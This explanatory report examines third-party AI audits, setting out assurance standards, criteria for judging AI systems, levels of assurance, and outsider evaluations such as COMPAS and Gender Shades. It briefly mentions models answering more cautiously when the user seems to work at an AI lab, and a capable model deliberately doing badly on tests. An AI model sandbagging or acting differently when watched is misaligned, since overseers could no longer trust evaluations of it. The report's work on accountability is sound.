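# Independence in third-party AI audits: how a formal audit differs from an informal evaluation

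## Audits, evaluations and commentary: the basic terms

In a third-party AI audit, an independent outsider gathers evidence about an AI system or the company that builds it, judges that evidence against written criteria, and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Journalists, companies and researchers also use the word "audit" more loosely. An evaluation is any test or measurement of what an AI system does, whoever runs it, with or without a pass mark. Unaffiliated commentary is published analysis by someone who has no agreement with the company and usually works from public information. All three can be done well, but they give readers different reasons to trust the findings.

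### One system, three examinations

Suppose a company (the developer) releases a new chatbot and publishes a safety report with it. In the report, the company claims that the chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help making a biological weapon, and that a committee of senior staff reviewed the test results before release.

A writer with no connection to the company reads the report and publishes an essay about it. The writer points out that the company gives a refusal rate without saying how many requests it is based on, and that last year's section on cyberattacks is gone. The essay relies only on public documents, so any reader can check its reasoning. But the writer has no new evidence about the chatbot and cannot find out whether the committee ever met.

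A research group goes further and runs an evaluation. Its members write 600 requests, send them through the public interface that customers use, and count the refusals. The refusal rate is 94%, and lower when they present the request as a short story. Other researchers can repeat the test, at least until the company changes the model. Anyone who uses the figure has to trust the group's choice of requests, and the group still has no access to the committee. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a real example, a set of tests that the nonprofit lab Transluce published in August 2026. Transluce's researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. These tests measured behaviour, which is useful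 even without a pass mark.

In a formal audit, a chatbot developer might hire an outside firm to check whether it followed a written industry code. The code requires a release committee to see the complete test results and record the reasons for its decision. The firm's staff read the committee's minutes, compare their dates with the test logs, interview committee members, and sign a conclusion stating whether the company met the code for that release. An insurer, or a hospital thinking of buying the chatbot, will never see the minutes and has to rely on the signed conclusion instead.

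A reader can judge the essay by its argument, and knowing who wrote it adds fairly little. The signed conclusion gives hardly any argument to inspect, so the reader has to rely almost entirely on the firm's competence and independence, and on how much it looked at. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes two ways this goes wrong. A hired firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers take for an endorsement of the whole system, or the firm turns out to have helped design the controls it tested.

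### First, second and third parties

People who write standards for manufactured goods have settled terms for who does the checking. According to NIST, the US government's standards institute, a first party is generally the supplier or manufacturer and a second party is the purchaser or user. A third party is independent of both and has no interest in their dealings. Governments have a separate role, checking compliance with their own regulations. In the example, the company's in-house testers are a first party, and a bank that tries out the chatbot before buying it is a second party. The writer, the research group and the contracted firm are all third parties.

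*Second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), an entry in the international technical vocabulary Electropedia, defines second parties by "a user interest in the object" and includes potential customers and organisations that represent users. By that definition, a consumer association that tests chatbots for its members is a second party, even if it has bought nothing.

An audit can be done by a company itself or by an outside party. A draft revision of the auditing guidelines from ISO, the international standards body, classed a company's internal audits as first-party audits and its audits of its suppliers as second-party audits (ISO, 2025). So an engineer who says "we audited the model" may mean that colleagues examined it. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be the better name when a product team examines its own product.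 A stricter usage reserves "audit" for work by independent examiners, which helps people outside the company because they can then infer from the word that the examiner was independent.

Besides the developer and the examiner, whoever commissions the work and the examiner's readers also matter. Nobody commissioned the writer. A charity's grant may have funded the research group. The developer hired the firm, though an insurer, a large customer or a government could have done so instead, and whoever does the hiring greatly influences the scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as people who need a reliable way to verify that promised safeguards exist. It adds that developers who share non-public information with outsiders typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers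 can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Someone who reads only the published summary may not know what the examiner agreed to leave out.

### Checking a claim, or judging against criteria

The research group and the firm also checked different things. The group tested the company's claim about itself, the 99% figure, while the firm compared the company's conduct with a code the company had not written.

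*Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes claim validation from evaluations that apply criteria independent of the developer's claims. It is a chapter of an early US government report on AI accountability, published in March 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. Claim validation means finding out whether a system performs as claimed, within its stated limitations. It lends itself to yes-or-no findings and has legal backing, because US consumer-protection statutes already provide remedies for false commercial claims. Evaluations that use independent criteria can be narrow, such as measuring accuracy or checking for unlawful discrimination, or can cover the governance and architecture behind the system.

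Companies that sent comments to the agency disagreed about what audits should measure against. The security firm Trail of Bits wanted audits to measure performance against verifiable claims rather than accepted benchmarks. The accounting firm PwC proposed a combination, in which management asserts that it complies with a recognised standard and a third party gives assurance on that assertion.

Both approaches have a weakness. A company chooses its own claims, so one that claims little is easy to verify but may still be careless. Outside criteria have to be written before anyone can apply them, and NTIA expected standards to lag behind the need for evaluations. It concluded that until standards caught up, evaluators would have to earn trust through the criteria and methods they chose. A developer's published safety policy has features of both approaches. The company writes it, as it writes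 its claims, but does so in advance, and an examiner can hold the company to it. Brundage and colleagues count such policies among the standards an auditor should apply, along with regulations and industry best practice. Their definition of an audit of a leading AI company includes both verifying claims and judging against standards.

One example of claim-checking is METR's 2025 review of a risk report that the AI developer Anthropic had written about its own models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, assessed whether the report contained enough information, whether its reasoning held up, and whether Anthropic had good reason to black out certain passages. METR found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete, the reasoning mostly clear with a few issues, and the redactions justified on balance.

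Much useful work neither checks claims nor judges a system against criteria. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) gives the example of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to provoke bad behaviour. Some red teams look for harms that nobody has foreseen, which calls for a varied group with freedom to explore. Others test a specific safeguard, which calls for specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. Because both are called red teaming, a company that has paid for one may believe it has the other.

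### Why anyone relies on an auditor

Financial audits addressed the same problem long before AI companies existed. Investors and lenders rely on a company's financial statements but cannot check the figures themselves, and the managers who prepare the statements want the results to look good. A financial auditor compares the books with accounting rules and signs an opinion, so thousands of readers can rely on one examination. NTIA notes that organisations such as payroll processors both rely on audited statements and reports from others and provide their own. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, told NTIA that AI assurance reports should also have a consistent format, so that readers can compare them and see the criteria, level of assurance and limitations.

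Brundage and colleagues, who advocate such a system for AI, argue that the public is in much the same position as the shareholder. They do not think more openness from companies would be enough, because much of the information that matters for safety is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. For example, a detailed account of how a safeguard works can help somebody break it. The company's own staff have the information, but they also have a reason to make the company look good. Outsiders may have no such reason, but most third-party assessments today draw only on public information and publicly available products. An auditor is supposed to be an outsider with access closer to that of the company's staff.

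The analogy with financial auditing is imperfect because AI has no equivalent of established accounting rules. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, calls effective AI assessment an open technical and policy challenge. It says that tests that reliably measure what the tester wants to measure are still notoriously hard to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. The legal writers Farley and Lansang nevertheless extend the analogy in *AI Auditing* (2025), arguing that governments should mandate AI audits and that professional auditors should carry them out.

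### Where the word came from

AI audits have roots in the social sciences as well as in accounting. In the social sciences, an audit study is a field experiment that tests for discrimination. For example, researchers send employers pairs of job applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and count the replies to each. The employers have not agreed to take part and do not know about the experiment.

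In the 2010s, researchers applied this approach to software. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard compared the ads that Google showed for different people's names. According to Nandi, a Black-sounding name was 25 percent more likely than a white-sounding one to bring up an ad hinting at an arrest record. Researchers at MIT tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found that they made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Diakopoulos lists other methods for auditing algorithms, including "sock puppets" (simulated users who record what a platform shows them) and browsing data that real people donate.

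The word "audit" came to AI from both accounting and social science, where it meant nearly opposite things. An accountant examines an organization's books with its agreement and signs an opinion, while a social scientist studies it from outside, without permission, and writes a research paper. The MIT study was an evaluation by the stricter definition, although Nandi calls it a seminal audit, and its finding doesn't depend on which term is used.

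The term "audit" has also been applied to tests of advanced models before their release. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4, released in 2023, to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. Some people described METR as the auditor of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* rejects that description and calls the work informal pilots or research collaborations. The testers had signed nondisclosure agreements, so they were neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the labs what they found, and there was no formal expectation that their findings would affect the decision to release. They also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. They could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and they never had the final version, which was better at solving problems than the versions they tested. METR's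 reasons for rejecting the title come close to a list of what a formal audit needs. METR now describes its output as measurement research and applied assessments.

The terms still have no settled definitions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) defined AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata, but said that norms for them were not yet well established. A year later, Bogen found people using "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" so interchangeably that the terms risked losing their meaning. A 2026 MIT Press book, quoted by Diakopoulos, defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of claims, expectations or standards, without specifying who performs it. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen and two co-authors use "third-party AI assessment"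 to cover assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying.

### Promised auditors, no agreed definition

The loose usage began to have practical consequences in late 2026. The signatories of a voluntary White House accord that September (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord provides for an external "auditor or evaluator", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

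There was no agreement on what either word required. Krywko reported in September that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Desai, whose company sells AI assurance and might well gain from stricter rules, objected that the accord did not settle who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Another working auditor asked for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly so that firms that do the job properly are not undercut by firms that don't. Bramwell (2026) wrote in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law requiring audits of large AI developers described "a profession that does not exist". As of early December, a developer could hire a firm to read its committee's minutes or to send 600 requests through the public interface, and in either case announce that it had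 hired an outside auditor.

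## The conditions that make an examination an audit

Accountants examine many things besides financial statements, including sustainability reports and compliance with the law. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for professional accountants worldwide, sets out the requirements for such examinations in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial results. The standard is still current, and IAASB (2026) made narrow changes to its rules on using outside experts, for work that begins on or after 15 December 2026.

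The IAASB reserves the word "audit" for financial statements and calls an examination of anything else an "assurance engagement". Most of what people call formal AI audits would therefore be assurance engagements. The examiner (the "practitioner") need not be an accountant, but anyone who claims to follow the IAASB's standard for these engagements must work under ethics and quality control rules at least as demanding as those for accountants.

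### Five elements

An assurance engagement needs separate parties, an appropriate subject, suitable criteria, enough good evidence and a written report. If the practitioner can see at the outset that one will be missing, and the client won't fix it, the practitioner normally has to decline the job or call it something other than an assurance engagement.

An audit involves at least three parties: the practitioner, the party responsible for the subject, and the people who will use the report. For the chatbot's release committee, these are the hired firm, the developer, and readers such as the insurer and the hospital. The developer can also use the report but cannot be its only user. The responsible party and the users can belong to the same company, as when a supervisory board wants assurance about its own executives. The practitioner must also be independent, which the accountants' code of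 ethics covers at length.

The subject must be identifiable, and people must be able to measure or evaluate it consistently. It can be a physical thing, a process or a company's conduct. If a developer changes its chatbot every week, "the version released on 3 March" is a better subject than "our chatbot". A subject can be one part of something larger, but then the practitioner should ask what the client has left out. The IAASB gives the example of a company that wants a report on its environmentally successful programmes while more significant ones are doing worse. An AI developer could do the same by commissioning a report only on its strongest safeguard.

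In an "attestation" engagement, the company measures itself and the practitioner checks the result, while in a "direct" engagement the practitioner does the measuring too.

Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and collecting more of it may not make up for poor quality. As a rule, outside sources are more reliable than the company's own, and watching a safeguard operate is better than asking someone about it. Minutes written during a meeting are better than a committee member's memory of it months later. The practitioner also asks the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant. If a client wants to restrict the work so much that the practitioner couldn't reach a conclusion, the practitioner has to turn the job down. If the restriction emerges after the work has begun, the practitioner must qualify the conclusion, decline to give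 one, or withdraw.

The practitioner's report names the criteria, summarises the work, states how much assurance it provides and separates the conclusion from any recommendations. A practitioner who finds a serious but contained problem gives a "qualified" conclusion, which approves everything "except for" that problem. If the problem affects the subject as a whole, the conclusion is "adverse". A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined, not later periods.

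### The tests for suitable criteria

Most of the difficulty with AI is in the criteria. The developer in the running example claims that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help making a biological weapon. Nobody can check that figure without knowing which requests to send and which answers count as refusals. Those rules are the criteria, and IAASB lists five characteristics that make criteria suitable:

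- Relevance: the result helps the intended users make a decision. A refusal rate for biological weapons may matter a great deal to an insurer, and less to a hospital worried about wrong drug doses.
- Completeness: the result leaves out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those users' decisions. Rules that cover only English requests may fail this test if the chatbot answers in forty languages.
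- Reliability: different practitioners who apply the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. Two people will often disagree about whether an answer is "harmful". They will disagree less about whether it contains any item on a written list of technical details.
- Neutrality: the result is free from bias. A developer that picks only requests its chatbot already refuses has not chosen neutral criteria.
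- Understandability: users can understand the result. If "refusal" includes answers that open with a warning and then help anyway, most readers will misunderstand the 99%.

Vague expectations and one person's impressions do not qualify as criteria. The intended users also need to be able to see the criteria, because the choice of criteria can change the conclusion even when everyone is honest. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the complaints it resolved and another by the customers who bought again within three months. The two measures could easily give different results.

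Practitioners can presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, and are relevant to the users. Criteria can also be less formal. The IAASB's examples include a company's own code of conduct and the number of times a committee should meet in a year. Someone can also write criteria for a single engagement, but the practitioner then has to do more to establish that they are suitable. Such criteria are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its users.

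### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and none

Assurance reports can deserve very different amounts of confidence, depending on the risk that the practitioner gives a clean conclusion about materially wrong information. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner works until that risk is acceptably low. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work and accepts more risk. In a third type of engagement, agreed-upon procedures, the practitioner gives no assurance. The last row of the table shows how each report might end if the subject were the chatbot developer's release committee.

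| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Agreed-upon procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to check | The practitioner | The practitioner | The practitioner and the client, in advance |
| Typical work | Inspecting records, testing the company's controls, seeking outside evidence | More questions to staff, fewer items examined, little or no testing of controls | The steps on the agreed list |
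| Possible ending | "The committee followed the code in all material respects." | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the committee broke the code." | "We read twelve sets of minutes. Ten recorded the reasons for the decision." |

Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty. Practitioners examine samples, and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB assigns no percentage to either level of assurance and considers assurance hard to quantify.

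Limited assurance is particularly easy to misread because it covers everything from slightly more than a trivial gain in confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. The report must therefore describe the work done and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. If anything suggests a material error, the practitioner must do more work until they can dismiss or confirm the suspicion. A firm that fails to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance can't switch to limited assurance for that reason.

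A separate standard, IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), covers agreed-upon procedures. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of steps, the practitioner carries them out and reports the facts, and readers draw their own conclusions. Suppose the chatbot developer pays a firm to send 600 listed requests and count the refusals, and the firm reports 564. Even if the count is accurate, the firm gives no opinion on whether those were the right requests or whether 600 were enough, and it has no duty to run further tests if it notices something odd. Readers of an assurance report rely on a judgement that the evidence supports a conclusion, and here nobody takes responsibility for that judgement.

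A practitioner must refuse the work if they know the steps are wrong for its purpose. However, independence is required only in some cases, and the contract must record whether it is. According to the IAASB, regulators, funding bodies and creditors use these reports. The reports suit readers who already know which facts to ask for, such as a funder checking how a recipient spent a grant. They are much less useful to the public, because most people cannot tell whether a list of AI tests was a good one.

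### Two definitions written for AI

Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" as an outside party checking a developer's safety and security claims and judging its conduct and AI systems by the standards that apply. Their definition requires "deep, secure access to non-public information" and covers general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best available. They use "verification" for confirming whether a particular claim is true and "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis. "Assessment" covers both, and an audit is one kind of assessment.

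ISAE 3000 lets a practitioner rely on public evidence if it is enough to support the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues, however, do not count an examination without inside access as a frontier AI audit, however careful it is. Confidentiality is one reason they give for requiring access. Another is that a company may use its most dangerous systems only in-house, where outsiders cannot test them. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test, so its answers alone could mislead the tester.

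The paper calls for access to model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and its place on the paper's four-level scale of assurance. It also calls for auditors to look at the whole company, because a sound test of one model can miss poor information security or bad decision-making. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out third-party assessments, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, and these organisations could get more work if developers accepted the paper's definition. The reasons for inside access don't depend on who gives them, but the case for requiring it in every audit is weaker, because an auditor can check a narrow claim about a public product from outside.

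*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) describes a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether an algorithmic system complies with a law or some other written framework. The criteria must be standard and public, the auditors must have standard training and accreditation, and at least some of the results must be published. The IAASB, by contrast, allows criteria and reports that only particular users see. A criterion audit must also produce an outcome readers can act on, such as a pass or a fail, whereas an impact assessment may end with an open-ended list of risks. Like Brundage and colleagues, Lam and colleagues require formal access to the system.

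Lam and colleagues, who have carried out such audits themselves, show how the framework applies to New York City's Local Law 144, which has required independent "bias audits" of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The auditor must at least assess whether a tool favours some racial or gender groups over others. For example, if a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women for interview, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75.

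Lam and colleagues needed eight criteria for the ratios alone. The company has to define the tool, describe the dataset and justify what it counts as a positive outcome. That choice matters because a tool may look fair when measured by interviews and unfair when measured by hires. They then added three criteria on governance and three on risk assessment, including a requirement that whoever is accountable for bias have real influence over changes to the product. The law doesn't spell out any of these six, so another firm could read the same law and check only the ratios.

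The company can also run the calculations itself and submit the evidence, which the auditor verifies, for example by watching staff repeat a computation. This is cheaper when a company has dozens of algorithms. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing by the auditor may better protect against rubber-stamping.

### Five hard cases

A benchmark leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a set of questions. The people who run it, the developers and the readers are separate parties, and the subject is clear as long as each entry names an exact version of a model. The scoring rules can be reliable too, since anyone who reruns the questions should get roughly the same score. The evidence is direct if the organisers run the tests, and weaker if developers send in their own scores. But the leaderboard lacks a written conclusion, signed by someone, that the scores are free of material error.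 A firm could provide one after checking that the organisers followed their own rules, but a hospital would still learn little about whether the top model is safe with patients, because the criteria would not be relevant to that decision.

Open-ended red teaming lacks the criteria an audit needs, because nobody has written down what would count as passing. The team may be independent, the model is an identifiable subject, and the evidence can be vivid, but the team can only report what it found. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while two weeks without one is weaker evidence that there is none, since a better team might have succeeded. If only the developer sees the results, the exercise also lacks outside users and looks more like consulting. A test of one safeguard under a fixed protocol, with a limit on successful attacks set in advance, comes much closer to an audit.

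Developers often quote outside tests in their own safety reports. An outside group might have access to a model for a few weeks before release and measure how much it helps with cyberattacks, after which the developer publishes two sentences about the result. The testers are separate from the developer, but the subject may be wrong because they may have tested an earlier version than the one released, as happened with GPT-4. The criteria may be incomplete, with rules for scoring the model but none for deciding which score is too dangerous. The evidence depends on the time and access that the developer allowed. However good the work is, the two sentences do not qualify as a written conclusion, because the testers did not write them and readers cannot tell how confident the testers were or what they were unable to try. The IAASB tells practitioners to consider, before accepting a job, whether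 the client means to use their name inappropriately. If the testers publish their own full report, the remaining doubts are about the subject, the criteria and the evidence.

A company's internal audit department fails the separation of parties because its staff work for the company they examine, even if it has a clear subject, good criteria and better evidence than any outsider. Lam and colleagues also class work by outside contractors as self-assessment unless there are strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because companies carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results. An outside practitioner can still use an internal audit department's work after checking the department's competence, its methods and how far its position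 in the company protects its objectivity.

A certificate for a management system can satisfy all five conditions and still mislead. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI risks, including through policies, governance and documentation. An independent certifier can examine evidence against the standard's requirements and report the result in writing. But the certificate applies to the management system, so it isn't evidence of how a chatbot behaves. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a biased hiring model.

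### The missing-criteria argument

Some people doubt that a proper AI audit is possible yet. In NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the US agency reported that commenters were divided on whether independent audits could take place before there were agreed criteria for every aspect. The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. An audit needs suitable criteria. Without them, two competent auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same system, and nobody can show which one is right.
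2. There are no agreed criteria for what people most want to know about an AI system, such as whether it is safe or fair.
3. Auditors cannot solve this by writing criteria for each job, because they will be under pressure to write ones that their client can meet.
4. So nobody can properly audit an AI system yet, and a firm that claims to have done so is selling an opinion under a misleading name.

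Hardly anyone disputes that audits need criteria, but there is good evidence that agreed criteria are missing, at least for the behaviour of AI systems. Verma and colleagues find that auditors lack standardised metrics, that laws set out abstract principles which are hard to apply, and that the few existing frameworks differ in scope and method. Some of the principles also conflict, as when openness about a system exposes trade secrets. Verma and colleagues call for clearer guidelines and better methods. NTIA thought the shortage of consensus technical standards hindered assurance and made audits less useful.

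The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content, and the European Commission used ISAE 3000 as a benchmark for the audit rules. Brown reports that the big accounting firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risks and followed its own policies. According to Brown, they had difficulty assessing how the algorithms behaved, and each firm had to develop its own criteria. Brown's company, BABL AI, sells audits and lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000, so it has an interest in calling the framework a success. That makes Brown's admission that the profession was not ready for the technical part more persuasive.

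ISAE 3000 allows criteria written for a single engagement if they pass the five tests, so the argument that only "agreed" criteria are suitable goes too far. Agreement across an industry would save the practitioner work and make reports easier to compare, but a report can be useful without it.

Pressure from clients is harder to address. Lam and colleagues describe "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the auditor most likely to approve them. They found little to stop auditors from making their audits as easy to pass as possible, and in New York a firm took a business risk if it held itself to stricter independence rules than the law required. Critics use the term "audit-washing" for weak audits that make a system look better than it is. If the criteria are published, outsiders who read them can notice the problem.

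### A company's own claims as criteria

NTIA replied to the sceptics that audits should at least be able to validate a company's claims about its governance controls and its system's performance and limitations. Auditors can check some of these claims, such as whether a committee met, even without an industry-wide definition of safety.

The reply works best for commitments. "A committee will review the complete test results before every release" is already close to a usable criterion, much like IAASB's example of how often a committee should meet. A performance claim needs more work because, in the terms of ISAE 3000, the developer's 99% is the information under examination rather than a criterion. The criteria are the rules used to produce the figure, so a company that wants it checked has to say which requests it used and what it counted as a refusal. Brown likewise argues that an auditor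 can't audit the claim that a system is fair but can check whether its selection rates for different groups stay within a stated tolerance.

If the developer says nothing about cyberattacks, an auditor has no claim about them to check. If that omission would matter to readers, the claims fail the completeness test and are not suitable criteria for a report on the chatbot's overall safety. An auditor could still report on biological weapons alone, as long as the report made that limit clear. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria, partly to avoid depending on the company's choices.

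A true claim may also describe a poor result. Confirming the 99% figure does not establish whether one failure in a hundred is tolerable when the subject is biological weapons. If a rival claims 97% on a harder set of requests and audits confirm both figures, a buyer still doesn't know which chatbot is safer.

Auditors also have to decide how much testing is enough, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Brown lists this among the questions the profession has not settled, along with how large an error must be to count as material. Statistics can partly answer the question of how much to test. If a chatbot refuses 99% of a large pool of requests, a firm that tests 600 of them at random will usually count between 2 and 11 failures. A count of 9 would be consistent with the claim, but also with a true rate of 98%, which would mean twice as many dangerous answers.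 The research group in the running example counted 36 failures, far too many to attribute to chance. The developer could still object that its claim was about different requests, and nobody could disprove that without published criteria.

Even a well-supported conclusion applies only to the version the firm tested. If the developer updates the chatbot a week later, readers may keep relying on a report about a system that is no longer in use. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

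## What an outsider can establish without the company's cooperation

Some of the best-known findings about AI systems came from people who worked without the company's cooperation. They used the product as customers, asked public bodies for records, or read what the company had published. They could establish a lot about what a system does and whom it affects, but much less about why it behaves that way or what happens inside the company.

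### COMPAS: two correct answers

COMPAS is a program that predicts whether someone who has been arrested will commit another crime. US courts have used its scores when deciding whom to release before trial and, in some states, when sentencing. Northpointe (now equivant), which sold the program, kept the exact calculation secret. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, tested the scores without knowing the formula.

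ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was a large county that used COMPAS and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, then looked for a new arrest within two years. A check of 400 random cases found wrong matches in 3.75% of them. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above "low" (1 to 4) as higher risk. These were the outcomes for black and white defendants:

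| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |

ProPublica found that among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants as low risk. *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's main article, described the software in its subheading as "biased against blacks".

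ProPublica had grouped defendants by whether they reoffended. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (now called equivant), answered with a 37-page critique that grouped them by risk rating instead. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of the black defendants rated higher risk reoffended (1,369 of 2,174), as did 59% of the white defendants (505 of 854), so a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* also lists statistical errors that, in the company's view, led to a false conclusion of racial bias.

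Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both sides if the two groups reoffend at different rates. In the Broward data the rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The proof rests on one equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates higher risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it does not.

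Suppose a tool assesses 100 people from each of two groups. In the first group, 51 will reoffend. The tool flags 51 people and is right about 34 of them. In the second group, 39 will reoffend, and the tool flags 39 and is right about 26. In both groups, two-thirds of the flags are correct and the tool misses a third of the reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 17 of the 49 people in the first group who won't reoffend (35%) and 13 of the 61 in the second (21%). Adjusting the tool to equalize those two rates will make the groups differ in how often flags are correct or how often the tool misses reoffenders.

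The dispute was about which measure of fairness should count. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about ProPublica's measure, while a judge who wants a score to mean the same thing for everybody has reason to care about Northpointe's. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Disclosing Northpointe's whole formula would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides had not agreed on criteria.

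ProPublica answered some of Northpointe's technical objections. Northpointe complained that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the error rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the gap between Black and white defendants widened when the reporters counted only high scores. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to get a high score. ProPublica also conceded that four of the 10,985 records in one analysis had overlapping dates, but this did not change the result.

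Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a larger mistake that neither side had noticed. ProPublica had dropped non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for two years but had kept reoffenders regardless. The dataset therefore contained 998 too many reoffenders, 40% more than it should have. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45% and distorted the 63% and 59% figures that supported Northpointe's case. It did not change the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data, although many researchers had already used the dataset without noticing.

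ProPublica could measure the difference in errors but never established what caused it. COMPAS used 137 questions, none about race. Northpointe told the reporters that the formula included education and employment but would not share the specific calculations, so they could not trace the difference to any question.

### Gender Shades: naming companies and testing again

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an MIT study, tested programs that classify faces by gender. The researchers needed no public records because the products were on sale. Their main work was building a fair test. Existing photo collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through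 products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

The products classified between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly, so a company could have truthfully quoted its overall accuracy without revealing how much worse its product did on darker-skinned women. Photographs from the African parliaments were often of lower quality, which might have explained the result. The researchers therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern.

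In December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper without their names, and in February 2018 they published the results with the names included. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions of their products. The last two columns show the difference between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

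| Product | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it influenced them. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. This comparison is weaker evidence that naming companies works, because nobody had tested those products in 2017 and they may have improved as well. The named companies may also have tuned their products to this test without fixing similar faults elsewhere.

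IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers in which its program was more than 99% confident. A customer who saw only one of the figures could not have known how much that threshold affected the error rate.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: reading a developer's own promises

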